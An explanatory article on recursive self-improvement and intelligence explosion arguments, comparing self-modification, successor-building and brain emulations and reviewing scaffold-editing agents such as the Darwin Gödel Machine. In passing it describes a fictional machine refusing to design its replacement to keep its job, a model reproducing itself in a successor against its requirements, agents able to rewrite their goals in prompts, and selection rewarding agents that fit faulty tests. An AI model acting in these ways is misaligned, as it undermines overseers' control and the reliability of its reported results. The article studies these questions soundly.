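# Self-modification, successor-building and brain emulations as routes to an intelligence explosion

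## The intelligence explosion and the systems that might drive it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI capability grows ever faster because AI does the work of improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in the 1960s, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued ever since about whether it could happen and how long it would take. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which improved AI systems contribute to further improvements in AI, would drive the explosion. People use "self-improvement" loosely here, both for an AI that edits the system it is running on and for one that helps to build a separate successor. Computer models of human brains might also do the work of improving AI.

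### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

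A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual task would, by definition, surpass them at designing AI too, so critics have to dispute either whether anyone can build the first such machine or how much better the second would be. Good addressed the first question with an argument about cost. He thought a machine with only ordinary human intellect would be a waste of money, since human reproduction makes brains more cheaply, but that if engineers could build one at all, doubling the money would probably produce ultraintelligence. His famous passage gives no figure for how much better the second machine would be, and most of the later dispute is about this question.

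In a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined putting a machine that cost perhaps $100 million to work on designing a better one, at which point he thought an "explosion" would clearly occur. He expected it to be abrupt because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, leaving only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the procedure as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it is constructed, and asking it for a far more economical and larger design. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

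In all three texts the machine designs another machine. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess at the principles behind later ones because ultraintelligent machines would design them. Self-improvement appears only as a fallback. In 1962 he worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. In both cases the machine improves by adding hardware, not by rewriting its own program.

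### Seed AI

That version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who later co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In September 1998 he announced a half-finished manuscript, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs". In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, he said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology.

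When a program improves itself, any gain can also increase the skill that produced it. In human science, by contrast, each discovery makes some further discoveries easier, but scientists' brains are much the same as human brains were ten thousand years ago.

The definition also assumes an AI whose intelligence is in source code that a good enough programmer could read and improve. Today's leading systems are mostly not like that, and much confusion about self-improvement comes from applying the 1999 picture to them.

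### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

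1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious for this subject. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of resources, or unwillingness to continue. Chalmers calls the whole process a singularity, but he does not mean that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, which is the strict mathematical sense of the word.

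He offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. He later gave the second argument less weight because of a point made by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Any species able to ask how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, however unlikely that was, so the human case is weak evidence that the process is easy.

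The second premise depends on an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers who have reached human-level intelligence with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

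Chalmers argues for premise three, the explosion itself, by mathematical induction. He labels the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. If AI₀ could make a system more intelligent than itself, then AI₁, being a better designer, should be able to improve on itself by at least as much, and so produces AI₂. The same reasoning gives AI₃ and so on up to superintelligence. Each step depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis needs to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then 49 generations are enough.

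Expressing gains in intelligence as percentages assumes a scale for measuring it, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a second version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can make systems that program better still. It also requires the capacities people care about to rise along with that one. This version suits present AI fairly well because researchers can test software skill. Chalmers leaves open whether skill at science or at running a company would rise with it.

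### The objection to the repeating step

Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, which makes possible only 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every system is more intelligent than its creator, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers raises this objection to his own argument and calls it perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, his term for reasons a self-feeding capacity might not exist.

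J. S. Hall, a writer on self-improving AI, considered an even weaker assumption, that people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves. That AI can then build another as intelligent as itself, but Hall notes that it does not follow that either can improve without limit. The process could repeat indefinitely without any gain in intelligence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed the point about shrinking gains in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument already excludes such a series, because it counts a system as the next in line only if it beats its creator by at least δ. This is logically correct but does little to settle the disagreement. Under that definition, a line of designers with shrinking gains has no next member, so the question becomes whether the next member will exist, which is the proportionality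 thesis again.

His more substantial answer, in the original article, is that the gains may well grow. A 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, making the next increase well above 10%. He notes that a fairly small difference in design ability among humans, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. If returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

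The Turing example shows only that small differences in ability can produce large differences in output on a problem nobody has worked on yet. In the self-improvement loop, each new designer inherits the problems its predecessor could not solve. Difficulty therefore rises along with ability, and the example does not show which rises faster. The argument from speed is sounder, but it supports a different conclusion, because a million fast researchers of roughly human ability are not the superintelligence described in premise three.

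The proportionality thesis is plausible but unproven. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky came to treat the question as one of growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. The answer depends on which part of itself the system improves, and a present AI system has several quite different parts.

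### How a present AI system is made and run

The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are built around large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a very long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that turns one set of numbers (representing text, for example) into another. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of those operations, and write it as a fairly short program. The program can do nothing useful without its weights, the learned numbers that the operations use, which hold the model's knowledge and abilities. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and engineers use a training process to find them instead of writing them by hand.

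Training starts with pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not very good at following instructions.

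Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method works especially well for tasks with a clear right answer, such as writing code that must pass tests.

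After a developer deploys a model, its weights usually stay fixed. A model that corrects a mistake halfway through an answer has not changed itself in any lasting way, because the correction exists only in the text. The developer can also run thousands of copies of the same weights at once, each on a different task.

The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts that contain the model's instructions, the tools it can use, the files that serve as its memory, and the code that calls it repeatedly until a job is finished. A change to the scaffold needs no training and takes effect the next time the system runs. A model that can write code can make such changes. According to Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement*, researchers proposed STOP, the Self-Taught Optimiser, in 2024. In STOP, a scaffold repeatedly improves itself while the language model inside it stays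 the same. This is a loop of the seed AI kind, but it changes only the outermost layer of the system.

Computing power limits all of this. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of it, and running many copies of the finished model adds to that. Research needs computing power too, because researchers usually test a new architecture or training method by training a model with it, so even a brilliant idea may have to wait until enough chips are available.

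The intelligence of a seed AI, as conceived in 1999, would be in its source code. A language model's code mostly specifies multiplications, and its abilities are in its trained weights. The model could rewrite its scaffold fairly easily. It could also set up further training for its weights, but this takes computing power and may damage existing abilities. Most of the old weights would not fit a substantially different architecture, so the model would have to train a new one more or less from the beginning.

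Zitong Yang, who defended a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI in March 2026, told the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who builds self-improving systems, is more hopeful. He told the same magazine that self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, and that solutions to every obstacle already exist and only need refining.

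A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It would have that person's abilities, so an emulation of a good AI researcher could do AI research.

This section compares four routes to an intelligence explosion. In self-modification, an AI changes the system it runs on and continues as the changed system. In successor-building, an AI helps to design or train a separate system. Teams of AIs could divide the design work among many copies or many different models, much as a laboratory divides work among its staff. Brain emulations could take over the jobs of the human researchers who design AI now.

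## What separates self-modification from building a successor

Self-modification and successor-building are easy to tell apart at the extremes, but many real and proposed systems fall between them because people judge whether something is "the same system" by several properties. These properties nearly always occur together in animals, but they can occur separately in software.

### Four tests

1. Does the AI change its own files or make a new system? Its own files are the code, weights and architecture from which it is currently running.
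2. Do memories and goals carry over? They do if the changed system knows what the old one knew and pursues the same ends.
3. Does the old system go on running? A stored backup does not count until someone starts it.
4. Did the changed system need training anew? Training anew starts from random weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of weights that already exist, does not count.

In a clear case of self-modification, the AI changes its own files, keeps its memories and goals, leaves no old version running and needs no training from scratch. In a clear case of building a successor, all four are reversed. The other fourteen combinations are mixed, and several describe systems that researchers have built or could build.

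| Case | What changes | Memories and goals carry over? | Old system goes on running? | Trained anew? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay fixed | Own files | Yes, unless it edits its instructions or memory files | Usually not | No | Self-modification |
| A model fine-tunes a copy of itself and hands over to it | A copy of its own files | Mostly | Until the handover | No | Mixed |
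| One model generation trains the next from scratch | A new system | Only through training data | Usually | Yes | Successor |
| An AI swaps its own architecture and keeps its knowledge | Own files | Yes, by assumption | No | No, by assumption | Self-modification, if it is possible |
| An emulation adjusts its own simulated neurons | Own files | Yes, if the change is small | No | No | Self-modification |

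In the scaffold case, an agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls scaffold editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent can open and edit everything in the scaffold. Even here, the tests for telling self-modification from successor-building can disagree. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies itself and evaluates the results, keeps an archive of its versions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how this lets promising changes continue along several lines at once. Old versions remain in use as starting points, so the outcome looks more like a family tree than one agent changing over time.

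When a model fine-tunes a copy of itself, the process looks like building a successor at first and more like self-modification later. During the fine-tuning there are two systems, and the original can compare them, reject the copy and try again. After the copy takes over, only one system remains, and it has most of the original's knowledge. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on which test one treats as decisive.

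Training the next generation from scratch produces a successor on every test, although some knowledge can still carry over. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, notes that developers can distil one generation's outputs, such as proofs and software tools, into the models of the next. The new model then learns from the old one's work without inheriting any of its weights.

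The architecture swap comes from *what do people mean by recursive self improvement*, a 2026 discussion on the online forum LessWrong. In the example, which the post calls completely unrealistic, a language model replaces its multilayer perceptrons (standard blocks of artificial neurons) with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a different type of block, and somehow keeps what it knows. A commenter suggested a milder version, in which the AI adds parameters set to zero and lets training change them. Connections with a weight of zero contribute nothing, so the enlarged network could at first behave exactly as before. The commenter thought this might count as "medium RSI", because the gain in efficiency would come only after a lot of training.

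An emulation that adjusted its own simulated neurons would change its own files and, if careful, remain recognisably the same person. It would probably want to test the change on a copy first, which would put it in the same position as the model that fine-tunes a copy of itself.

### "Easy" and "hard" RSI

The swap is the LessWrong post's example of "hard" RSI, in which an AI changes itself other than by adjusting its weights. The new version has exactly the same memories and goals but makes better use of computing power or data. In "easy" RSI, AI becomes good enough at research to replace human researchers and develops other, better AI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI. The author suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

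These definitions handle borderline cases badly. A model that fine-tunes its own weights meets neither definition, because hard RSI excludes changes to weight values and easy RSI requires a different AI. An agent that makes its scaffold more efficient seems to qualify as hard RSI, even though that is about the easiest change in the table.

The post also claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, because the AI creates no successor. This is true only because hard RSI is defined as keeping the AI's goals the same. The definition gives no reason to expect that a real modification would preserve them. An AI that already had the wrong goals would also keep them through a perfect self-modification. One commenter raised this problem with the example of a fictional AI that is misaligned before it upgrades itself.

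Lermen draws the line differently in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites the cognitive algorithm it is running on. His example is a model that realises its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. His main requirement is that the AI understands its own workings, which none of the four tests measures. A language model could fine-tune its own weights and pass all four without understanding why the new weights work better. Lermen expects AI-automated research to look much like human research, with AIs curating data and tuning settings while the model remains a black box.

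### Wider definitions

Many writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for both routes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the term to an AI improving its own files and to one building an entirely new system, even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. This broad usage suits his purpose because his equations relate the rate of improvement to the current level of capability, and they don't depend on whether the next system is the same individual as the last.

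Genewein and colleagues make the choice explicit. They mean the "self" in a purely structural way, as a sign that the improvement process refers to itself, and say that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. They distinguish three mechanisms by analogy with human evolution:

- Genetic RSI produces better code and designs, including designs for chips.
- Memetic RSI produces reusable work, such as papers, tools and an agent's saved notes, that spares later systems the effort of doing it again.
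- Cooperative RSI frees resources through specialisation and reinvests them in a larger or more specialised group.

This division does not match the one drawn by the four tests, since saved notes are memetic whether the same agent rereads them or a new model trains on them. It also conflicts with the LessWrong wiki's entry *Recursive self-improvement*, which describes humanity's accumulation of knowledge and infrastructure as self-improvement but denies that it is recursive. The disagreement is about whether better books and tools count as improving the improver or only its circumstances.

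In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classifies software by how deeply it can change itself. At the lowest level, which he calls self-modification, a program alters the appearance of its code without improving it, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the next level, a program tunes itself but runs into diminishing returns. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and soon stop improving. At the third level, recursive self-improvement, a program can repeatedly replace its underlying algorithm with a completely different approach. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of this in 2015.

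Yampolskiy excludes buying more hardware from recursive self-improvement (RSI), because it does not make a system better at improving itself. An AI that invented a faster kind of memory would qualify. Good suggested that a machine might improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which by this standard would count as RSI only if the machine had designed the equipment. Yampolskiy also separates direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, from indirect RSI, in which humans and AIs or several AIs work together. This distinction depends on who does the work, so it doesn't match the line between self-modification and successor-building either.

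For some of its most prominent users, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has also shifted from meaning self-modification to meaning building successors. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) collects definitions going back to Good. In the 2007 version of Yudkowsky's definition, a seed AI is designed for self-understanding and self-modification. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that could "design an improved version of itself", which could mean either route. By June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic were using RSI for an AI that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Clark then called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speedup compounds.

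Some economists have stopped using the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Two researchers writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use RSI for any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, while others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, or growth with no human involvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which the two wrote with seven other economists, notes that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology in history. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

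### What makes improvement recursive

Researchers who build self-improving systems mostly ignore the question of identity and look for changes that last and affect later changes. Chen and colleagues observe that weight adjustments made during use may last only for a session, while scaffold changes can accumulate indefinitely. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* defines self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about, so a lasting change is not enough. An agent qualifies if it rewrites the rule for adding to its memory, but not if it only keeps adding under a fixed rule.

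A change can also affect the next round without improving it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural recursion, where an inherited change controls a later round, and effective recursion, where the change produces successors that are better under independent assessment for a comparable budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter formal criterion. A system must help produce its successor, which must then achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. The process is recursive improvement if this holds over several generations.

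Some evidence suggests that this kind of recursion makes a difference. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent's gains tapered off quickly when a fixed agent made every change, but continued when the improved agents made the changes.

None of these criteria requires self-modification. For example, two AIs that cannot edit themselves could edit each other. Each edit would make one of them a better editor, which would then improve the other, so the process would be recursive.

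### Whether the distinction is only verbal

One commenter on *what do people mean by recursive self improvement* could not see how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The doubt is reasonable. Suppose one model updates its weights in place, while an identical model makes the same updates to a copy and deletes the original an hour later. Both processes end with the same weights on the same kind of hardware, so inspecting the final systems would not reveal which model had modified itself.

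The distinction is harder to draw because developers run many copies of a model. If one copy produces better weights and the developer installs them everywhere, one could accurately say either that the model has modified itself or that one copy has replaced thousands of others. Yampolskiy raised a similar problem about code. If recursive self-improvement eventually replaces most of a program's source code, it is unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

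Self-modification and delegation also raise the same logical difficulty. An agent that hands decisions to a second agent has to trust any judgement the second agent might make. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that a machine about to rewrite its own source code is in the same position, because it has to trust that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. The machine therefore cannot consistently assert that even its present reasoning is sound, so the difficulty remains even if the later system counts as the same machine.

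Formal models can distinguish self-modification from building a successor. In the usual model, an agent's actions affect only its environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives each action a second component, which sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use next. An agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing the policy it already has. Building a successor can be an ordinary action in such a model, because the successor is part of the environment and the builder's own policy need not change. The builder can keep acting and might later disagree with its successor.

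Building a successor also involves giving it values, which a system's future self would already have. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that constructing another agent raises the problem of value loading, or getting the right values into a system, more directly than delegating to one's future self does.

The use of the word "self" is therefore a matter of convention in the mixed cases, but the tests rest on facts that a developer can check. Whether the old weights are still running and whether training began from random numbers both affect the time and money involved. An AI's own view of its successor could also matter. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that regards its successor as another self may have reason to reproduce itself in that successor instead of following the requirements it received.

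### Practical differences

A system that edits itself has to keep working, or at least be able to restart, whereas a designer starting from scratch can change everything, including the architecture. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-editing system, such as the encoded goals or the module that checks each change, would have to stay the same in every generation, like the stretches of DNA that many species share. Protecting those parts would make the process safer but limit how far it could go.

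Cycle time depends mostly on which layer the AI changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes improving the model's weights as the slower loop and improving the scaffold as the faster one. Fine-tuning a copy takes about as long as fine-tuning the original, so self-modification is not inherently faster. It tends to look fast because the scaffold is the part that present agents can most easily edit. Lermen expects much faster feedback for an AI that understands its own algorithm, but language models do not understand theirs. Whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on the length of each cycle, which Ord calls the generation time.

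A scaffold edit also takes less computing power than building a new model, because it avoids the training runs. A failed successor wastes computing power but leaves the old system intact, whereas a bad edit made in place can disable the only system able to undo it. Keeping the old version and testing the change separately avoids this danger, but requires running or storing more than one version. A careful self-modifier would therefore act much like a successor-builder, at least until it was confident in the change.

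It is harder to say which route better preserves an AI's goals. Lermen thinks an AI that understands itself would probably know how its preferences are encoded and could more easily preserve them, while a line of successors might drift further from the original goals with each generation. That is plausible for changes to weights. But in many current agents, the task and its limits are written in the prompt, which is part of the scaffold. Such an agent could change its goal by editing one sentence of the prompt, without changing any weights.

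## An AI that edits its own running system

### The feedback argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues for a rapid explosion by contrasting human knowledge, which kept growing, with human brains, which stayed much the same. Agriculture, science and computing brought huge gains, but nobody could use them to build a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make all three kinds of improvement, so he expects its growth curve to rise well above the human one.

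Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by a slow process whose methods hardly changed, and he sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If improvements to an AI are about as hard to find, but the AI searches for them itself, each gain speeds up the search for the next. He predicts that a self-improving mind will either get stuck, because it is too weak to find improvements that matter, or improve rapidly, and he expects few cases in between.

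The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty curves for evolution and for AI engineering almost certainly differ. He also thinks that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period. If so, progress could have stayed steady even as further gains became harder. The record does count against the pessimistic claim that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

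A rival view, which Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is based on the world economy, where billions of intelligent people have reinvested their gains for decades and growth has been roughly exponential, without collapsing or exploding. Yudkowsky answers that all those people had fixed brains, so their record is weak evidence about minds that can improve themselves.

He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron can set off fissions that release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products, and the pile needed these delayed neutrons to bring k above 1. If the prompt neutrons,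 those released immediately by fission, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In this comparison, a code edit is like a prompt neutron and a new chip factory is like a delayed one. An AI that can reinvest its gains should prefer the ones that arrive quickly. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded for a year, is more than 6,000-fold, far larger than a hundredfold gain that takes the whole year to arrive. This assumes that the hourly gains continue, which the critics doubt.

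### Whether the feedback needs self-editing

The argument requires each round of improvement to make whoever carries out the next round better at it, but it doesn't require an AI to edit itself. If an AI trains a more able successor that takes over the research, the improver has become more able, just as it would if the AI had rewritten its own code. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his working notion of self-improvement covers an AI that writes a successor or an entirely new AI, and even one that earns money to rent more servers.

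Self-editing could still be the quicker or cheaper way to pass on an improvement, depending on which layer the AI changes. But an agent that rewrites its tools and prompts while its weights stay fixed misses most of the benefit. Much like a human scientist, it gets better tools but does its thinking with the same brain as before.

Nearly all self-editing systems that researchers have built so far are of this kind, so they are a better test of how much an AI can gain from improving its own tools than of what happens when every part of it can change.

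### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest form of self-editing in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it is trying to maximise.
2. While it works on its ordinary tasks, part of the program searches through possible proofs.
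3. It looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching on.
4. When it finds one, it makes the switch. The new code may contain a different proof searcher.

The proof must show that making a change now is better than continuing to search, because a good change might still be worse than another the machine would have found an hour later. The same proof also covers improvements to the way the machine improves itself, so the design needs no separate level of machinery for those.

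Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. This alone would not rule out a Gödel machine, which doesn't need to judge every possible change, only to find some that it can prove are good.

The practical obstacle is worse, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights will react to a change in its tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a seemingly useful tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on how the model was trained and what task it faces, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse the agent in another. Without axioms that cover such effects, a Gödel machine would not harm itself, but it would keep searching for a proof and stay unchanged.

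According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the first feasible approximations appeared when capable language-model agents arrived. These agents tested their changes instead of relying on proof.

### Agents that edit their scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is the best-documented example. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes like this:

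1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
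5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The agents could change their prompts, their tools and the order of their steps, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost of access to the models significant.

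The experiments used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, which an agent solves by editing the project's files until its tests pass. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing one file from scratch. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, except when attempting Polyglot tasks, for which they used o3-mini.

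| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, subset used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini substituted as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet substituted | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
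| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents discovered sensible, fairly ordinary improvements. They learned to view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, to replace a particular string instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more computing power than making one, so some of the improvement probably comes from the extra computing power.

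The two Polyglot results are another reason for caution. The score rose by 24 points on the tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 on the full benchmark. A search that keeps the best of 80 agents will favour some that were lucky on those tasks, and the headline SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks that guided the search. The transfers to other models and benchmarks are better evidence of a real improvement, although the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

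The most useful result for the feedback argument is that gains soon tapered off when a fixed agent wrote every change. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent built only on the latest version, and one bad edit made later progress harder. The best agent in the full SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that line.

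All this assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at editing itself. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that higher scores alone do not show whether a system's way of producing updates has improved. They make this point about the system that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built at about the same time as the DGM and described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Like the DGM, it is a single agent that solves coding problems and edits its own code, and it improved on benchmarks, but it lacks the DGM's open-ended search through less promising versions.

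The DGM's fixed-editor comparison partly addresses the objection because it varied which agent did the editing. A more direct test would compare the results when early and late agents each modify the same starting code.

### The trouble with SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to leave only solvable tasks, but the filtering missed many faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about one in six problems across the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation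 that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

These flaws mean the DGM's 50% figure deserves much less weight, but the conclusion that agents can improve their own scaffolds still holds. The agent used the same model before and after its modifications, so anything the model had memorised was available from the start, although a better scaffold could have made the memorised solutions easier to use. Faulty tests are a subtler problem, because a search that selects agents by test results can reward guessing what the tests require. On Polyglot, which is less well known and less likely to have been in the training data, the score still roughly doubled.

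It is hard to write a program that scores code correctly, even for people who are looking for mistakes. For *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) wrote their own scorer for SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of SWE-bench, and tested it on patches known to be correct. It failed 23 of the first 50, all because of errors in the scorer. An agent that improved itself against such a scorer would have learned to write code that fit those errors.

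### Later designs

The DGM cannot edit much of its loop, and most systems that build on it try to make more of the loop editable or to choose parents better. Gödel Agent, which predates the DGM, is the most literal case of editing a running system. It uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while the program runs. Live-SWE-agent also changes its scaffold during use, mostly by making new tools as it works on a software problem.

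The Huxley-Gödel Machine, co-designed by Schmidhuber, addresses the gap between an agent's ability to solve tasks and its ability to produce good descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good parent if its offspring do well. This measure is closer to what the Gödel machine was supposed to maximise, but it is estimated from a limited number of descendants and proves nothing about later ones.

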